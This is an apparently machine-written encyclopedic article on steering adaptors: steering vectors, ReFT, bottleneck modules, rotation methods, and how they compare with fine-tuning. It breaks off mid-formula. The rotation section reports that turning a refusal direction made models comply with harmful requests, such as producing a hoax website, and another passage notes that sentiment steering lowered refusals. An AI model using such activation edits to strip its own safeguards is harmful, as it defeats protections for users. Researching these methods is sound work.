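# Steering adaptors: inserting a learned vector or module into a language model's layers to change its behaviour

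## What is a steering adaptor?

A steering adaptor is a small learned vector or module that changes the output of one or more layers of a language model while the model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers use adaptors to change a model's tone, its truthfulness, how readily it refuses dangerous requests, or which topics it brings up. The adaptor acts on the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model is running, and whoever runs the model can strengthen, weaken or remove it.

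In *Activation Addition*, an early demonstration from 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, which was already an old, small model. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model went on to call the person disgusting. The researchers then computed a fixed list of numbers from the words "Love" and "Hate" and added it inside the network, without retraining the model or editing the prompt. The continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

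### One token's path through a layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer turns the word into an ID number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns the ID into a list of d numbers, called the token's hidden state, h. In GPT-2-XL, d is 1,600, and in GPT-3 it is 12,288.

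The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, or blocks: 48 of them in GPT-2-XL, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP, handles each token on its own: it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that expands it (typically to four times d), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to d numbers. Neither part replaces the hidden state. A "skip connection" carries the old value around each part and adds the new output to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

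a = h + Attention(h)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

where Attention(h) also depends on the other tokens. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and the program picks the next token and starts again.

Since every part only adds, the hidden state at any depth is the original list plus everything the earlier layers contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They note that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer actively deletes it. So a vector that an adaptor adds at layer 16 is still there at layer 17, every later layer receives it as part of its input, and attention can carry its effects to other tokens. However, they also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove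 old content by adding its negative.

### The general form

An adaptor takes the hidden state at some point on this path and replaces it with

h′ = h + α · δ(h)

Here δ(h) is the change the adaptor computes, and α is the steering strength, a single number. In the simplest case, δ(h) is the same vector v for every token, called a steering vector. For example, if a toy hidden state is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (0, 1, 0) and α is 2, the new hidden state is (0.2, 1.0, 0.5). Setting α to zero leaves the original model unchanged, and a negative α pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction. More complex modules compute δ from h, so different tokens get different changes.

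Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, use this form and distinguish three places for it: before the MLP, straight after the MLP, and after the whole block, once the skip connection has rejoined. The formula itself is silent on such choices. *ReFT*, a paper about training changes of this kind, has a definition that makes them explicit. An intervention, in *ReFT* (2024), is a triple ⟨Φ, P, l⟩:

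- Φ is a function that takes in d numbers and gives back d numbers.
- P is the set of token positions where the function applies.
- l is the layer.

At layer l, each hidden state h at a position in P becomes Φ(h), and the others stay unchanged. The computation then continues with these states. An adaptor of the general form is the special case where Φ(h) = h + α · δ(h).

In one experiment by Turner and colleagues, Φ added the difference between the hidden states for "weddings" and for a blank space, at a strength of 1, and P held only the first few positions of the prompt. They tried all 48 layers as l, keeping the two prompts, the strength and P fixed. Φ still changed with l, because the method takes the difference from the hidden states at the same layer where it adds it. The steering worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and weakened after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of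 completions contained wedding words, against about 2% without the vector.

### Why adding a vector does anything

It is not obvious that this should work. Adding arbitrary numbers to the working memory of an ordinary program would normally crash it or produce garbage. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) contains a bare formal version: if the concepts C₁ to Cₙ are present, and each has its own vector cᵢ, then

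h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If hidden states really were sums of this kind, adding a concept's vector would introduce the concept, subtracting it would remove the concept, and neither would change the other terms.

The idea comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Even there, the results depended on the test set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

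The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, is false, and the survey collects the counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week as points on a circle. Llama 3 8B and two other models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as points on a spiral. Researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives, and the difference correlated with how often the two names occur together in the training text.

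The weak version holds that some features are directions. There is plenty of evidence for this from sentiment, refusal, truthfulness, political leaning and many other features. But the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". They want every claim to specify a single feature, model, layer and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

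A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can show that they contain information about a concept, but not that later layers use it. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. An adaptor built on a direction that a probe can read but later layers don't use would do nothing useful.

The mathematical results that derive linear structure from the way models are trained also apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find that steering works best in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this gap as an open problem. No theorem justifies adding a vector at layer 15 of 28, for example, and people do it because it has tended to work. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering only needs approximate linear structure to be common and stable. That seems right, but it means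 the hypothesis gives good reason to try an adaptor on a given concept without guaranteeing that it will work.

Directions can also overlap, so steering one concept can unintentionally change another. If two concepts have unit directions f₁ and f₂, the dot product h · f₂ measures how strongly the second is present in the hidden state h. Adding α · f₁ to h changes that measurement by α(f₁ · f₂), which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. With an overlap (f₁ · f₂) of 0.3 and a strength (α) of 10, the measurement rises by 3. Braun cites a case from 2023 in which steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

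### Prompts, weights and hidden states

There are older ways to change what a model does. Prompting means asking for the behaviour in the input text. Full fine-tuning continues the training and can alter every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, sits in between. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learn an addition to it, so that an input x gives

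W₀x + BAx

B has only r columns and A only r rows, so adding BA can change the output in at most r independent directions. The number r is called the rank. A square matrix of GPT-3's width has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have about 98,000 at rank 4. After training, an engineer can merge BA into W₀ and can later subtract it to recover the original matrix.

LoRA needs a weight matrix to attach to, and the residual stream has none. An adaptor can act there directly.

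| Method | What it changes | How to undo it | Can its strength vary while the model runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Delete the text | Only by rewording |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all the weights | Reload a saved copy | No |
| LoRA | Chosen weight matrices | Subtract or detach BA | Only if BA stays unmerged |
| Steering adaptor | Hidden states at chosen layers and tokens | Set α to zero | Yes, through α |

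In Ostermann and colleagues' analogy, fine-tuning reshapes a landscape, prompting picks a different starting point in it, and steering deflects the path of an object already rolling across it. They therefore recommend changing the weights if the new behaviour should be global and permanent, prompting for quick and exploratory work, and steering when the change is temporary, conditional or local.

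They also grade the methods on eight criteria, based on earlier literature. Steering gets a plus for specificity (changing the target and little else), while prompting and LoRA get mixed marks. Of the three, only steering gets mixed marks for combining several changes at once and for ease of use. The grades are a qualitative synthesis, which they call "indicative rather than definitive", and at least one looks generous. Steering vectors computed from contrasting examples get a plus for reliability, yet Braun's thesis examines why such vectors have little effect, or even the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

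The border between prompting and steering is thinner than the table makes it look. In "prefix tuning", engineers place learned vectors in front of the real text inside each attention part, like a prompt made of numbers. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, worked through the algebra and found that the output of each attention head becomes

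h ← (1 − λ)h + λΔh

where λ is the share of attention that falls on the prefix and Δh is what the prefix contributes. So a learned prefix amounts to a change in a hidden state, with λ as a gate that decides token by token how strongly it acts. LoRA and the small inserted modules of the time came out in much the same form, h ← h + s · Δh.

### What "toward user intentions" means in practice

To make a steering adaptor, somebody first has to express the wanted behaviour as paired examples that do and do not show it, preferences between two answers, or written instructions. A training method then turns that material into numbers. The adaptor can reflect only what the material captures, including anything it captures by accident. If all the honest examples happen to be short and all the dishonest ones long, the resulting vector will probably encode some brevity as well as honesty.

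The same word can refer to different features. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender" in language models. One studied the change from "king" to "queen", and the other studied gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. Someone who wants a less biased model but builds an adaptor from king-and-queen pairs has specified the wrong feature, and the calculations used to build it won't reveal the mistake.

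It can also be hard to tell what a set of examples specifies just by reading them. Turner and colleagues built a vector from "I love talking about weddings" minus "I hate talking about weddings". It produced more talk of weddings, although one might expect a general push toward enthusiasm, since weddings appear on both sides. When Braun wrote the training examples for the same behaviour in seven different prompt formats, the resulting vectors performed about equally well but pointed in noticeably different directions, so no unique direction stands for the behaviour.

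### Two traditions

The words "adapter" and "steering vector" come from separate lines of research. Adapters were developed to save storage, because in 2019 a company that served many text-classification tasks needed a full fine-tuned copy of its model for each. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) froze the model BERT and inserted two small "bottleneck" modules in every layer. Each module reduced the hidden state to a few numbers, applied a nonlinear function, expanded the result to full width and added it to the module's input. The modules had almost no effect at first, so training began from the original model's behaviour. On the GLUE benchmark they scored 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and added parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task. The method aimed for task accuracy and did not involve concepts or directions.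 *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses the word more broadly for any modular, parameter-efficient method.

The second line of work came from researchers who wanted to know what hidden states contain. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze a small GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make it produce one chosen sentence. Such vectors recovered the sentences almost perfectly when added at layer 6 or 7 of 12, but failed badly when added just before the output. They cited Houlsby's modules as a motivation and suggested that their own success in the middle layers might explain why those modules work. Each sentence needed its own search, which Turner and colleagues avoided in 2023 by subtracting the hidden states of one prompt from those of another. A year later, *ReFT*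 returned to training, using ordinary fine-tuning objectives, and reported interventions with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The vocabularies had also merged by 2026, when Adila and colleagues wrote the steering update as δh and called it an "adapter".

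## What can the inserted vector or module be?

In the general form h′ = h + α · δ(h), the change δ can be anything from a fixed list of numbers to a small neural network. The table shows what one example of each common form does to a toy hidden state, h = (2, 1, 0), and to two others that differ from it only in the second number. The counts are for one layer, where d is the width of the hidden state and r is the rank.

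| Form | Learned numbers | Result for (2, 1, 0) | Result for (2, 5, 0) | Result for (2, 0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | d | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 4.5, 0.5) | (2, −0.3, 0.5) |
| Gated vector | 2d + 1 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 4.5) | (2, 0.2, 0) |
| LoReFT | 2rd + r | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Bottleneck module | 2rd | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 5, 5) | (2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Rotation in a fixed plane | 2d | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 0.2) |

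### One vector for every token

For a steering vector, the formula becomes

h′ = h + αv

In the table, v is (0, −1, 1) and α is 0.5, so the second number falls by 0.5 and the third rises by 0.5, whatever they were before. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, v has 4,096 numbers. The formula is the same whether those numbers come from averages over examples, from gradient descent, or from a second network that generates them from a written request.

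A fixed vector moves every token by the same amount, so the differences between tokens don't change. Tokens at (2, 1, 0) and (2, 5, 0) are four apart both before and after the change. The vector therefore can't bring a concept to a chosen level across tokens. It also can't skip tokens where the concept is already weak, so in the last column it pushes 0.2 below zero.

The layers above are nonlinear, though, so one vector can still have complicated effects. *ReFT* trained 4,097 numbers at a single layer of LLaMA 7B and applied them only to the last token of a short, meaningless prompt. The prompt never changed, so this amounted to adding one fixed vector. For most choices of layer, the model then recited the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. With random tokens in place of the book, it could recite at most 128. The model had probably already memorised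 much of the book, so the vector mostly had to trigger the recital.

The scaling factor α is mathematically redundant, because doubling it and halving v changes nothing, but it is hard to choose. If it is too small, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the model doesn't follow the user's instruction. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that the right value differs from vector to vector, and that finding it takes hundreds of sampled responses each time. They instead train α together with v. From an analysis of very wide networks, they derive that the two learning rates should be inversely proportional. An engineer still has to tune the starting values and learning rates, but only once for a given layer of a given model.

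### A vector with a gate

A gate lets the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, w is a second learned vector, and b is a single learned number. At d = 4,096, that makes 8,193 learned numbers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) use this form in *Steer Like the LLM* because they found that prompting strongly changes the hidden states of some tokens and barely changes those of others.

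With w = (0, 1, 0), b = −0.5, α = 1 and the same v as before, the gate for (2, 1, 0) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the result matches that of the fixed vector. For (2, 0.2, 0) the gate is ReLU(−0.3) = 0, so the token is unchanged. For (2, 5, 0) the gate is 4.5, which brings the second number down to 0.5 again. With these settings the adaptor caps the second number at 0.5, which no fixed vector can do.

The gate can only push along v, and it can never reverse the push because ReLU is never negative. In this example v also points along the third number, so the gate adds to the third number whatever it subtracts from the second. A badly chosen v does the most unintended damage on the tokens where the gate's output is largest.

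### Overwriting part of the hidden state

The main method in *ReFT* is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has r rows of d numbers each, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Multiplying h by R reads off r coordinates. Wh + b computes the values that these coordinates should have instead, and Rᵀ writes the difference back into the hidden state. Because of the right angles, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

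Rh′ = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

The old values are gone, and everything outside the r-dimensional subspace stays exactly as it was.

In the example, r is 1, R = (0, 1, 0), W = 0 and b = −1. The old coordinate is 1 and the new one should be −1, so the difference of −2 turns (2, 1, 0) into (2, −1, 0). If the old coordinate were 5, the difference would be −6 and the result would be the same. If b were also 0, the formula would set the coordinate to zero, as the projections that erase a concept do. A nonzero W lets the new value depend on the rest of the hidden state. R, W and b together contain 2rd + r numbers, or 32,772 at rank 4 in LLaMA 7B.

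The formula comes from an experiment that tests what a subspace encodes. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy the r coordinates from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it should if those coordinates encode the concept. LoReFT also overwrites the r coordinates, but with learned values instead of values copied from another run.

DiReFT is a simpler variant that drops the subtraction and the right angles, which makes training faster:

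h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT has the same number of parameters as LoReFT and can express exactly the same functions. LoReFT is DiReFT with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R. To convert DiReFT to LoReFT, choose perpendicular rows for R that span the same subspace as the rows of W₂, and absorb the leftover factor into W and b. So if one method scores better than the other at the same rank, layers and token positions, the difference must come from training.

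Skills trained in separate subspaces can also be combined to some extent. *ReFT* trained half of a rank-8 LoReFT to complete sentences in German and the other half to follow instructions, on 1,000 examples each. With both halves switched on, LLaMA 7B answered English questions in German, a combination it had not seen in training. The paper showed this on a few prompts and reported no scores.

### What the 2024 experiments found

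The *ReFT* experiments used models that are now old: LLaMA 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and the much smaller RoBERTa models. The adaptors changed only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. On LLaMA 7B, for example, it trained the equivalent of 0.031% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.826% for LoRA.

| Task | Model | LoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
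|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight commonsense tests (accuracy, %) | LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Eight commonsense tests (accuracy, %) | Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Four arithmetic tests (accuracy, %) | LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Four arithmetic tests (accuracy, %) | LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions (wins against an older OpenAI model, %) | Llama 2 7B | 81.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
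| GLUE language tests (average score) | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 87.4 | 88.2 |

LoReFT's lead on commonsense tasks is real but smaller than it looks, because DoRA, a stronger variant of LoRA, had already scored 78.1 on LLaMA 7B and 85.2 on Llama 3 8B. LoReFT also trained for more passes over the data than the other methods. When trained for the same number of passes, it still scored 79.5 on LLaMA 7B, so the extra training explains little of its lead.

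On arithmetic, however, LoReFT did worse than LoRA. With LLaMA 7B, it scored 26.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while LoRA scored 37.5%. The researchers suggest that a change to the prompt tokens loses influence as the model writes out a long chain of steps, and that the task is harder.

The most useful result for choosing a form comes from a smaller experiment in the LoReFT paper, which repeated the arithmetic tests with parts of the formula removed. With only h + Rᵀb left, which adds a fixed vector at each layer, LLaMA 7B averaged 31.3. Overwriting the subspace with a constant gave 37.1, and letting the new values depend on h gave 42.6. Leaving out the subtraction but keeping Wh gave 42.9, practically the same, as the algebra predicts. So letting the adaptor use the hidden state improved the average on this task. However, these variants all ran with settings tuned for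 the full formula, which may have put the fixed vector at a disadvantage.

### Bottleneck modules

The most flexible of the common forms is the bottleneck module, a descendant of Houlsby's 2019 design:

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

Here φ is the nonlinear function between the compression W₁ and the expansion W₂. With r numbers in the middle and no biases, the module has 2rd parameters, which is 65,536 when r = 8 and d = 4,096.

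If φ is the identity, this is DiReFT without the constant b. If φ is ReLU, each of the r channels is a gated vector with b = 0, and the module adds them up. In the opening example, two channels can add the absolute value of the second number to the third if one reads the second number, the other reads its negative, and both write to the third. Then (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 0) becomes (2, −1, 1), while (2, 0, 0) stays the same. A linear map plus a constant can match any two of these results but not all three.

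This extra power seems to matter little in practice. Adila and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear modules on Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. In models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two performed about equally well at every rank. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a small reasoning model scored 84.3% with the linear module and 84.7% with the nonlinear one.

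The same researchers compared ReFT and LoRA again on newer models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B), using six reasoning benchmarks. This time ReFT scored below LoRA on all four models, and its average score was 2.8 to 10.9 points below that of full fine-tuning. Their own linear bottleneck module, with the same number of parameters as ReFT, stayed within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. In a separate instruction-following test, ReFT scored slightly above LoRA (10.96% against 10.52%), but the margin of error was about as large as the difference.

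The LoReFT formula can represent every linear bottleneck module of the same rank, so its poor results in 2026 can't be due to the formula being too restrictive. *PreFT* (2026) more plausibly attributes them to LoReFT's original starting values, which alter the hidden states before training, so that training begins from a damaged model. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, a higher rank did not reliably improve the original LoReFT, but new starting values and a scaling factor fixed this. Changing only some prompt tokens, as the original method did, also limits how much ReFT can learn. The 2026 results are therefore much stronger evidence against the 2024 recipe than against overwriting a subspace.

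Even the fixed vector did better than the 2024 results suggest. In Adila and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B with one trained vector at every layer averaged 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, and with a rank-1 module it averaged 0.9 below. The vectors' gap was larger on GSM8K, at 4.3 points. For many purposes, then, a more elaborate form adds only a few points.

### Rotations

Adding a vector usually changes the hidden state's length, or norm, as well as its direction. Some researchers consider this a flaw and rotate the hidden state instead. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024), an early method, builds on reflection, which preserves length. If u is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between unwanted and wanted hidden states, then h − 2(u · h)u is the mirror image of the hidden state h across that boundary. The method learns how far to turn each unwanted hidden state and leaves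 the others unchanged.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is a difference in means, for instance between harmful and harmless requests. The other, b₂, captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. If P is the part of h that lies in the plane, and |P| is its length, then

h′ = h − P + |P|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Specifying the two axes takes 2d numbers, and the angle θ replaces α as the adjustable setting. In the table, the second and third coordinates define the plane and θ is 90 degrees, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1).

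One argument against adding a vector is that hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, so a strength that works at layer 10 may be far too weak at layer 25. Most current models also rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention block and MLP. After this step, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) are identical, but adding the same vector before it turns the first further than the second. Rotating by a fixed angle turns both by the same amount.

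In experiments, turning θ through a full circle took models from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. When asked for a hoax website, Qwen 2.5 7B refused at 20 degrees, complied at 200, and offered a site about spotting misinformation at 300. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, but the 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, and one of them answered English requests with refusals in Chinese. The text became much more coherent when only activations that already leaned toward the refusal direction were rotated.

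The formula discards the original angle within the plane, so (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) both become (2, 0, 1). That may be fine for a behaviour like refusal, which is more or less on or off. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found almost no orderly relation between the angle and the model's honesty. The method also handles only one attribute at a time. *ORBIT* (2026) combines several rotations to try to remove this limit.

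Spherical steering, from You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, needs only one direction s of length one, so d numbers. It turns the whole hidden state toward s and keeps its length. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes the method, it acts only when the hidden state lies sufficiently close to the opposite of s. In a simplified version without that condition, one chooses a target γ, the cosine of the angle to s, and computes

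h′ = |h|(γs + √(1 − γ²) · u)

where u is the direction of whatever part of h is at right angles to s. With s = (0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.6, the state (2, 1, 0) becomes about (1.6, 0.8, 1.34). The first two numbers shrink by a fifth to make room for the third. Addition could reach the same direction at (2, 1, 1.68), with the first two numbers intact and the whole state 25% longer.

The shrinking can hurt. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested both halves of the argument for rotation on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The first half held up. Classifiers given only the direction of a hidden state recognised truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as classifiers given the whole state, while those given only its length did little better than guessing.

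The second half, that keeping the length protects the quality of the text, failed under strong steering. At γ = 0.7, the spherical method made models much worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Making the rotated state 20% longer improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect. Addition also did better than strict rotation when the researchers chose α separately for each token so that both methods reached the same angle. They suspect that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room left for other information, as in the toy example. They recommend setting the angle and the length separately, but have no rule yet for choosing the length on a new model.

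## Where in a layer does it go, and can it replace changing the weights?

An adaptor can go at several points inside a layer. In the table, a = h + Attention(h) is the hidden state after the attention part. The formulas again leave out some rescaling steps.

| Site | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| Before the MLP | a + MLP(a + δ(a)) |
| After the MLP | a + MLP(a) + δ(MLP(a)) |
| After the block | a + MLP(a) + δ(a + MLP(a)) |

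Adding a fixed vector v after the MLP or after the block gives the same result, a + MLP(a) + v. The two sites differ only when the adaptor computes its change from its input, which is MLP(a) after the MLP and a + MLP(a) after the block. The extra term, a, contains the contributions of attention and all the earlier layers.

Researchers have mostly used trial and error to choose where in a layer to insert an adaptor. Adila and colleagues instead took fine-tuning as the standard and worked out where an adaptor has to act to have the same effect as a small change to the weights.

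### Imitating a change to the MLP's weights

The MLP in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models multiplies its input by two matrices, W_g and W_u. It applies a nonlinear function φ to the first result, multiplies the two results number by number (written ⊙), and multiplies the product m by an output matrix W_d:

MLP(a) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g a) ⊙ W_u a

Suppose an adaptor changes the input by a small amount Δa and leaves the weights alone. By the product rule, the output changes by about

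W_d [(φ′(W_g a) ⊙ W_u a) ⊙ W_gΔa + φ(W_g a) ⊙ W_uΔa]

Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly and the input stays the same. The output then changes by about

W_d [(φ′(W_g a) ⊙ W_u a) ⊙ ΔW_g a + φ(W_g a) ⊙ ΔW_u a] + ΔW_d m

The two brackets have the same form, except that the first has W_gΔa where the second has ΔW_g a, and likewise for W_u. The last term, ΔW_d m, comes from changing the output matrix and has no counterpart in the first expression. Both formulas are first-order, so they ignore products of two small changes.

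A toy case shows why changing the MLP's input cannot always replace changing its weights. Suppose m is a single number, 4, and the output matrix is (3, 0), so the MLP's output is (12, 0). Fine-tuning changes the matrix to (3, 0.5), and the output becomes (12, 2). A different input cannot produce this output, because it only changes m, and the second number stays at zero. An adaptor placed after the MLP can add a sixth of the first number to the second. This gives (12, 2) when m is 4 and (18, 3) when m is 6, the same outputs as the fine-tuned matrix.

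Real output matrices are less restrictive. They can usually produce outputs in every direction, so for any single token, some change to the MLP's input would give the desired output. But an adaptor placed before the MLP would have to compute the right change for every token, and each change would have to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity. An adaptor placed after the MLP can add the missing term directly.

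For a linear adaptor at that site, the equivalence is even exact. If the adaptor multiplies the MLP's output by a matrix A and adds the result, the layer computes

MLP(a) + A · MLP(a) = (I + A) W_d m

where I is the identity matrix. This is what an MLP with the output matrix (I + A)W_d would compute, however large A is. Such an adaptor is a weight change under another name, and an engineer could fold it into the model.

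### Past the skip connection

Fine-tuning usually changes the attention part too, and those changes reach the end of the layer through the skip connection. Adila and colleagues therefore place their ideal adaptor, which they call the oracle, after the whole block, so that it covers both paths. They define the oracle as the difference between the hidden states of the fine-tuned model and those of the original.

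To support this choice, they measured a small Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. The MLP's output had 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. They conclude that an adaptor after the MLP covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning. This doesn't follow, because they measured the size of the outputs, not how much fine-tuning changes them. A fairly small output could still account for most of the change.

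The argument about the adaptor's input is better. If the MLP output zero for every token, an adaptor after the MLP would receive the same input each time and could only add a fixed vector, whereas one after the block would still receive *a* and could treat tokens differently.

The reverse problem also exists. An adaptor after the block receives only the sum a + MLP(a), and may be unable to recover the MLP's share from it. Suppose that a linear adaptor after the MLP makes certain changes across a set of tokens. If the best linear adaptor after the block tries to copy them, its squared error, as a fraction of the total squared change, is

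Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) sin² θᵢ

Each σᵢ is the size of one independent component of the changes. The angle θᵢ measures how far that component's pattern across tokens is from the patterns that the sum can reproduce. With two components of equal size and angles of 0 and 30 degrees, the error is ½ × 0.25, or 12.5%. The error is zero if all the angles are zero. So an adaptor after the block usually looks better, but no theorem guarantees that it can do everything one after the MLP can.

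### How close the trained module came

Adila and colleagues put a linear bottleneck module of rank 8 after every block. They trained it on six tasks: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), Winogrande, school science questions (ARC-Challenge), two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and nested list calculations (ListOps). They tried five learning rates for each method and averaged five runs, except for full fine-tuning, which had only one run.

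Training the module updated about 0.04% of the parameters. Its average score was lower than full fine-tuning's by 0.2 points on Llama 3.2 1B, 0.7 on Gemma 3 1B and 0.9 on Qwen 3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored higher than full fine-tuning on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps.

In these tests, the module roughly matched LoRA while training about a tenth as many parameters, but it did not consistently beat it. LoRA did worse than the module on the two 1B models, averaging 2.2 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, but on Qwen it averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning. Its poor average on Gemma comes entirely from ListOps, where it scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning and its five runs varied widely. On the other five tasks, LoRA averaged 0.4 points above full fine-tuning on Gemma, and the module averaged 0.7 points below.

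The results are also weak evidence about the site itself. ReFT, the main steering baseline, already acts on the residual stream after the block, so the site can't explain its much lower scores. LoFiT, which acts on the attention heads, is a more relevant baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoFiT averaged 9.2 points below full fine-tuning, compared with 1.7 for one trained vector after each block. Most of the difference comes from Winogrande, where LoFiT scored 48.7%, about the same as guessing between the two options. On Qwen 3 4B, LoFiT did better than the vectors (2.3 points below full fine-tuning, compared with 3.4). Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of the site from the effect of acting at every layer.

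Outside these benchmarks, the module did at least as well as LoRA. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the small reasoning model scored 81.5% with LoRA and about three points more with the linear module. In the instruction-following test, the module scored 11.0%, close to both LoRA and full fine-tuning (11.5%).

### What each method cannot express alone

Steering and fine-tuning can get similar scores even though they can't compute all the same functions. Adila and colleagues show this with a layer that outputs x + F(x), where x travels along the skip connection and F(x) = ReLU(x) is the MLP's contribution. Scaling the MLP's output weight by α gives x + αF(x), which leaves x unchanged. A linear adaptor after the layer gives β(x + F(x)), which scales both terms by the same amount.

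Suppose the layer should output half of x:

| | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Wanted output | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight change only (α = −0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steering only (β = 0.25) | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both (α = 0, β = 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When x is −1, F(x) is zero, so changing the weights has no effect. Steering alone can give the correct output for the positive inputs or for the negative one, but not for all of them. When the two are combined, the weight change removes F(x) and the adaptor then halves what remains.

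Real layers are wider than the one in the example. An MLP with one channel for ReLU(x) and another for ReLU(−x) can reconstruct x by subtraction, so a weight change alone is enough. If x and F(x) occupy different directions in the hidden state, an adaptor can separate them, although it may need very large coefficients. The example therefore proves that the two methods differ, but how much using only one hurts performance in practice has to be measured.

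Training both together isn't straightforward either. Early in training, LoRA and the adaptor receive similar error signals and tend to learn the same correction twice. Adila and colleagues prevent this by forcing the adaptor's changes to be at right angles to LoRA's. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions in which LoRA can change the output, they replace the adaptor's expansion matrix W₂ with

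(I − VVᵀ) W₂

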